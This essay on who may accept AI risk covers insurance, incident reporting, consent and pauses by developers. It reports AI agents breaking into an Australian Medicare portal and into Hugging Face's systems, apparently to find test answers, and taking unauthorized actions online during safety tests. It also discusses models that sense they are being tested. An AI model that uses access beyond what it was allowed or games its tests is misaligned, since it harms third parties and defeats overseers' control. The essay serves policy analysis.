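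The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 misbehaves more in real use, because a model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would.

### Why rough estimates can still help

An insurer that refuses to estimate AI risk may still be covering it. If its policies don't mention AI and it charges nothing extra for AI losses, it has in effect priced them at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. A company that releases a model without estimating the danger has also taken the risk. Jia and colleagues advise insurers to start with small trial policies instead of waiting for perfect data. A $1 million policy limits the insurer's loss on each client while it learns what claims look like.

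A rough estimate may also be good enough for the decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and would halve the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. It is worth buying if the chance without it is above 0.1%. Experts whose estimates run from 0.2% to 3% disagree by a factor of 15, but they should all support the safeguard.

Experts' estimates of the risk that remains with the safeguard run from 0.1% to 1.5%, so if the developer's limit is 1%, some experts will think the risk acceptable and others won't. In that case, the developer should use the high end of the range or find better evidence before going ahead. Rough estimates are therefore more useful for choosing safeguards than for deciding that a system is safe enough.

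Numerical estimates can also mislead. A board that reads "0.7%" in a report may treat it as a measurement, even though another team would have written 0.1% or 4%. Stating the range and the assumptions behind it makes this mistake less likely.

### Data that would settle the question

To supply the missing data on everyday losses, CSIS and AIUC both want NIST to run a voluntary database of AI incidents, modelled on the one NASA has run for American aviation since 1976. Pilots report near misses because NASA removes their names and reporting gives them some protection from punishment. CSIS would also require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

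Each report should include the model and version, the task, the safeguards in use and the cost of any harm. Companies would also have to report how much they use AI, or the database would have the same weakness as the counts of lawsuits. If 1% of companies suffer a particular loss each year, one year of data from 10,000 similar companies would include about 100 losses, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

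Because one model's failure could affect many clients at once, insurers could start by recording which models each client depends on. These records would show how much an insurer could lose if a model failed, but not how likely it is to fail.

Developers could check whether tests understate misbehaviour by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on similar tasks in real use. If reviewers checked 30,000 real tasks and found no serious misbehaviour, the rate would probably be below 1 in 10,000, assuming they would have recognised it.

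The best evidence about catastrophes may come from near misses. American nuclear regulators estimate how close each serious reactor incident came to damaging the core, and AI investigators could do something similar. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. For each case, investigators could work out which safeguards failed, which held, and how often the ones that held fail in other tests.

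## Who bears the harm when someone else chooses the response?

Even a perfect estimate of the remaining risk doesn't determine who may accept it. A developer can accept the risk of its own losses, but many of the people its systems could harm, including some who have never heard of the company, never agreed to the risk.

In most countries, no outside body has to approve a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. A worried developer can hold back voluntarily, but this lowers the total risk only if its rivals don't take over the work and do it less safely.

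### The same choice from two sides

Suppose a recruitment firm's software wrongly rejects 100 good applicants a year, and each loses $2,000 in wages while looking for another job. Only 5% of them find out and win compensation. The firm could pay a recruiter $50,000 to reread borderline rejections, which would prevent 80 of the mistakes. It could go back to human readers, who would cost an extra $120,000 and wrongly reject 60 people. Or it could keep using the software unchanged and deal only with the claims.

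| Firm's response | Firm's yearly cost | Applicants wrongly rejected | Loss left with applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the claims | $10,000 | 100 | $190,000 |
| Transfer them to an insurer | $13,000 | 100 | $190,000 |
| Change the application terms so that half as many succeed | $5,000 | 100 | $195,000 |
| Mitigate by rereading rejections | $52,000 | 20 | $38,000 |
| Avoid the software | $126,000 | 60 | $114,000 |

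The cheapest response for the firm is the worst one for applicants. Rereading would prevent $160,000 of harm for $50,000, but it would leave the firm $42,000 worse off than accepting the claims. If the firm had to compensate everyone it wrongly rejected, accepting would cost $200,000 and rereading only $90,000. Liability law is supposed to make the firm pay that compensation, but applicants rarely learn why they were rejected.

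Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure, which is more likely when harms are spread thinly, delayed or hard to trace.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time.

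The agent got the portal's server to run its commands without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. The model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

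OpenAI chose the response to this risk when it ran the agent without its usual safeguards. Its executives may have been warned. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees told top executives the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Marcus is a fierce critic of OpenAI, the employees spoke anonymously, and their warning may not have concerned this agent.

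| Who | What they stood to lose | Chance to object before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's executives | Money and reputation | They could have delayed the tests |
| OpenAI's employees | Perhaps their jobs, if they complained | Two gave a general warning about monitoring |
| Services Australia, which runs Medicare | Control of its servers and data | None, because it didn't know about the agent |
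| Patients | Their privacy, in a worse breach | None |

OpenAI could accept the risk to its own reputation, but it wasn't entitled to accept the risk to Australians, which it imposed on them. Services Australia also made choices on patients' behalf. The flaw in the portal existed before the agent found it, and staff checked the inbox for security tips only once a day.

OpenAI's slow warning added to the danger, because Services Australia couldn't fix a flaw it didn't know about, and other attackers could have found it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but didn't email the agency until 10 September. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company wanted to finish investigating first, and later conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

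The Australian prime minister's department, PM&C, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, and recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with a deadline. But about 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach, so a reporting deadline could have shortened only the remaining 29. A three-day deadline would have brought the warning forward by 26 days, while better monitoring of the agent could have brought it forward by twice as much.

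OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its own handling of the incident (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to members of parliament in October (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

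### Whether the people exposed must agree

Albanese's two judgments are consistent if it is wrong to expose people to a risk without their agreement, even when little harm results. On this view, only the people exposed to a risk, or a public body acting for them, may accept it, just as a surgeon needs a patient's permission even for an operation that will probably help. Even an accurate cost-benefit calculation by a developer can't replace their agreement, because the developer may receive most of the benefit while strangers suffer most of the harm.

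*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society must decide how much risk it will tolerate in return for the benefits before anyone can answer "How safe is safe enough?", and that AI governance has largely skipped this discussion. The paper draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis and who estimated in 1969 that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. If that is roughly right, a level of risk that a chatbot's subscribers accept could be far too high for bystanders.

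Starr inferred which risks people accept from the risks they already lived with. When Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly in 1978, many said existing risks were too high. People may put up with a danger only because they can't escape it, so a lack of protest is poor evidence that they consent to it.

The main objection to requiring everyone's consent is that it would stop most useful technology. Every ambulance driver puts pedestrians at some risk. If a system exposes a million people to a risk, and each is independently 99.999% likely to agree to it, the chance that they all agree is only about 1 in 22,000. A single refusal would deprive everyone else of the benefits.

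The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a less demanding test. Exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, pedestrians face some danger from ambulances, but they may need one themselves.

Hansson's test seems better than a universal veto, but the Medicare agent would struggle to pass it. Australians may eventually benefit from better models, but no Australian body had considered whether that was a fair exchange for the risk. Approval from an American regulator wouldn't have helped much, since Australians don't elect the government that appoints it. A public body can most plausibly consent for people when it answers to both those who could be harmed and those who will gain.

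### How much risk the public would tolerate

Such a body would need to know what risks people find acceptable. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying. The researchers put the risk of death from flying at 1 in 30 million per flight and say that expert assessments of the risk from AI are at least 4,000 times higher.

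The comparison with flying is shaky because a flight lasts a few hours, while people may be exposed to AI all the time, and experts disagree enormously about the chance of a catastrophe. Respondents also gave up nothing by saying that AI should be as safe as flying. The survey is more informative about what would reassure people. Noetel (2026), one of the researchers, reports that nine in ten respondents said measures such as safety testing, independent audits and incident reporting would increase their trust.

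Australians have also become more worried. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, up from 52% in 2024.

American voters seem to want stricter rules too. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters, who preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative they were offered. But people can support a rule without caring much about it. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Some may doubt that anyone can prevent extinction, and others may have used "likely" loosely.

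Other industries have much more precise limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In addition to the upper limit of 1 in 10,000, British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. The paper suggests public consultation as one way to set similar limits for AI. The surveys suggest that most people want someone other than the developer to check its work, but they can't provide numbers for those limits.

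### Outside checks before release

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that no established mechanism existed for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before a model is released. Outside reviews such as METR's depend on the developer's cooperation. China comes closest to an exception. Since 2023 it has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment, but the assessment focuses on the content these services may generate.

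Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that Brussels has been able to order a model off the EU market since August, which lets it reverse a developer's decision to release one. But this power applies after a release, and it couldn't have stopped the Medicare agent, which OpenAI never sold.

In the AI Policy Institute poll, 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. OpenAI is building a shutdown system, but if only the developer controls it, the developer would still decide how much risk other people face.

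Australia's government plans to go further. It wants a regulator that can penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly, Information Age reports. It has also accepted a recommendation to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that its model causes. The legislation isn't due until 2027. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people who could do the checks.

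The United States is less likely to require approval soon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress in June to reject approvals before release and instead fund testing by the Commerce Department. Testing would give outsiders evidence but no power to block a release. Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that lawmakers were still divided in September. Bengio and colleagues' finding therefore remains largely true.

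### Whether one developer's restraint helps

Developers sometimes withhold a model without being ordered to. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of a new Astra model, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives then asked the company to continue its pause until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after scrapping the earlier release.

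Whether this kind of restraint lowers the total risk depends on what rivals do. Suppose two developers do the same amount of work, but the careful one has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and its rival has a 2% chance.

| What happens | Careful developer's risk | Rival's risk | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| The careful one pauses and the rival changes nothing | 0% | 2% | 2% |
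| The careful one pauses and the rival takes over all its work | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| The careful one pauses and the rival halves its own work | 0% | 1% | 1% |

If rivals don't cut back their own work, a pause lowers the total risk when

f × r < 1

*f* is the share of the paused work that rivals take over, and *r* is the ratio of the risk when rivals do that work to the risk when the careful developer does it. In the example *r* is 2, so the pause helps as long as the rival takes over less than half the work.

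In effect, Anthropic bet that this product could exceed 1. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which had been in its safety policy since 2023. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

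This argument is fairly strong for a developer whose rivals already have similar models. It is weaker for the leading developer, because rivals may need months to reproduce its most advanced work, and a pause could give everyone time to improve safeguards. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none will stop, even if each would prefer a general pause.

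In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Some of the signers were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so the total doesn't measure support for a pause.

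Anthropic and its critics could both be partly right. A pause by one company might achieve little, but dropping the commitment removed a limit that outsiders could have held the company to.

### Slowing down together

Developers could avoid losing work to one another by agreeing to slow down together, but such an agreement might be illegal. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

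The subscribers will have to prove there was an agreement, and similar public statements are usually not enough to prove one. If there was an agreement, a concern for safety might not excuse it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

Before the lawsuit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They have reason to be cautious, because companies that agreed to delay dangerous models could use the agreement to keep prices high or shut out new competitors. Subscribers would pay for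 that, but many of the people a slowdown might protect aren't subscribers and have no part in the lawsuit.

A law requiring every developer to slow down would remove most of this problem, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. But it wouldn't bind foreign rivals, and American developers worry most about those in China. Axios reported that the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September. In November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

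Neither government publicly committed to slowing development or to letting the other inspect its models, so the talks give developers little reason to expect foreign rivals to stop. The incident channel may be useful sooner. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a warning within days would let the hospital fix the flaw much faster than Services Australia could.

### Evidence that would settle the question

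Whenever a release is delayed, researchers could ask customers which model they used instead and how they used it. Suppose 1,000 businesses had planned to give the delayed model access to their files, and 600 of them gave that access to a rival's model that exceeds its instructions three times as often. Then f × r would be 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, and the delay would have increased this kind of harm. If only 200 had switched, f × r would be 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, and the delay would have reduced the harm.

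Measuring the delay's effect on more distant dangers would require records of how much computing power rivals used for training before and after it. A government would probably have to demand these records. Researchers would also need the rivals' earlier plans, because a company that sped up after a competitor's pause may have intended to do so anyway.

Surveys could measure consent better by making people choose between specific options. For example, researchers could ask people to choose between a free medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers and a $5-a-month one that does so once in 100,000. They could ask a separate group about risks to bystanders, such as an agent that might break into a hospital where the respondents are patients. If users and bystanders chose very different limits on risk, a developer couldn't substitute its customers' consent for everyone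 else's.

A government could test whether outside approval would change much by giving an independent panel the evidence that developers had before 40 past releases, with the models' names removed. If the panel rejected only one or two, compulsory approval might add little except delay. If it rejected 15, including most of the models that later caused serious incidents, the case for giving outsiders a veto would be strong.
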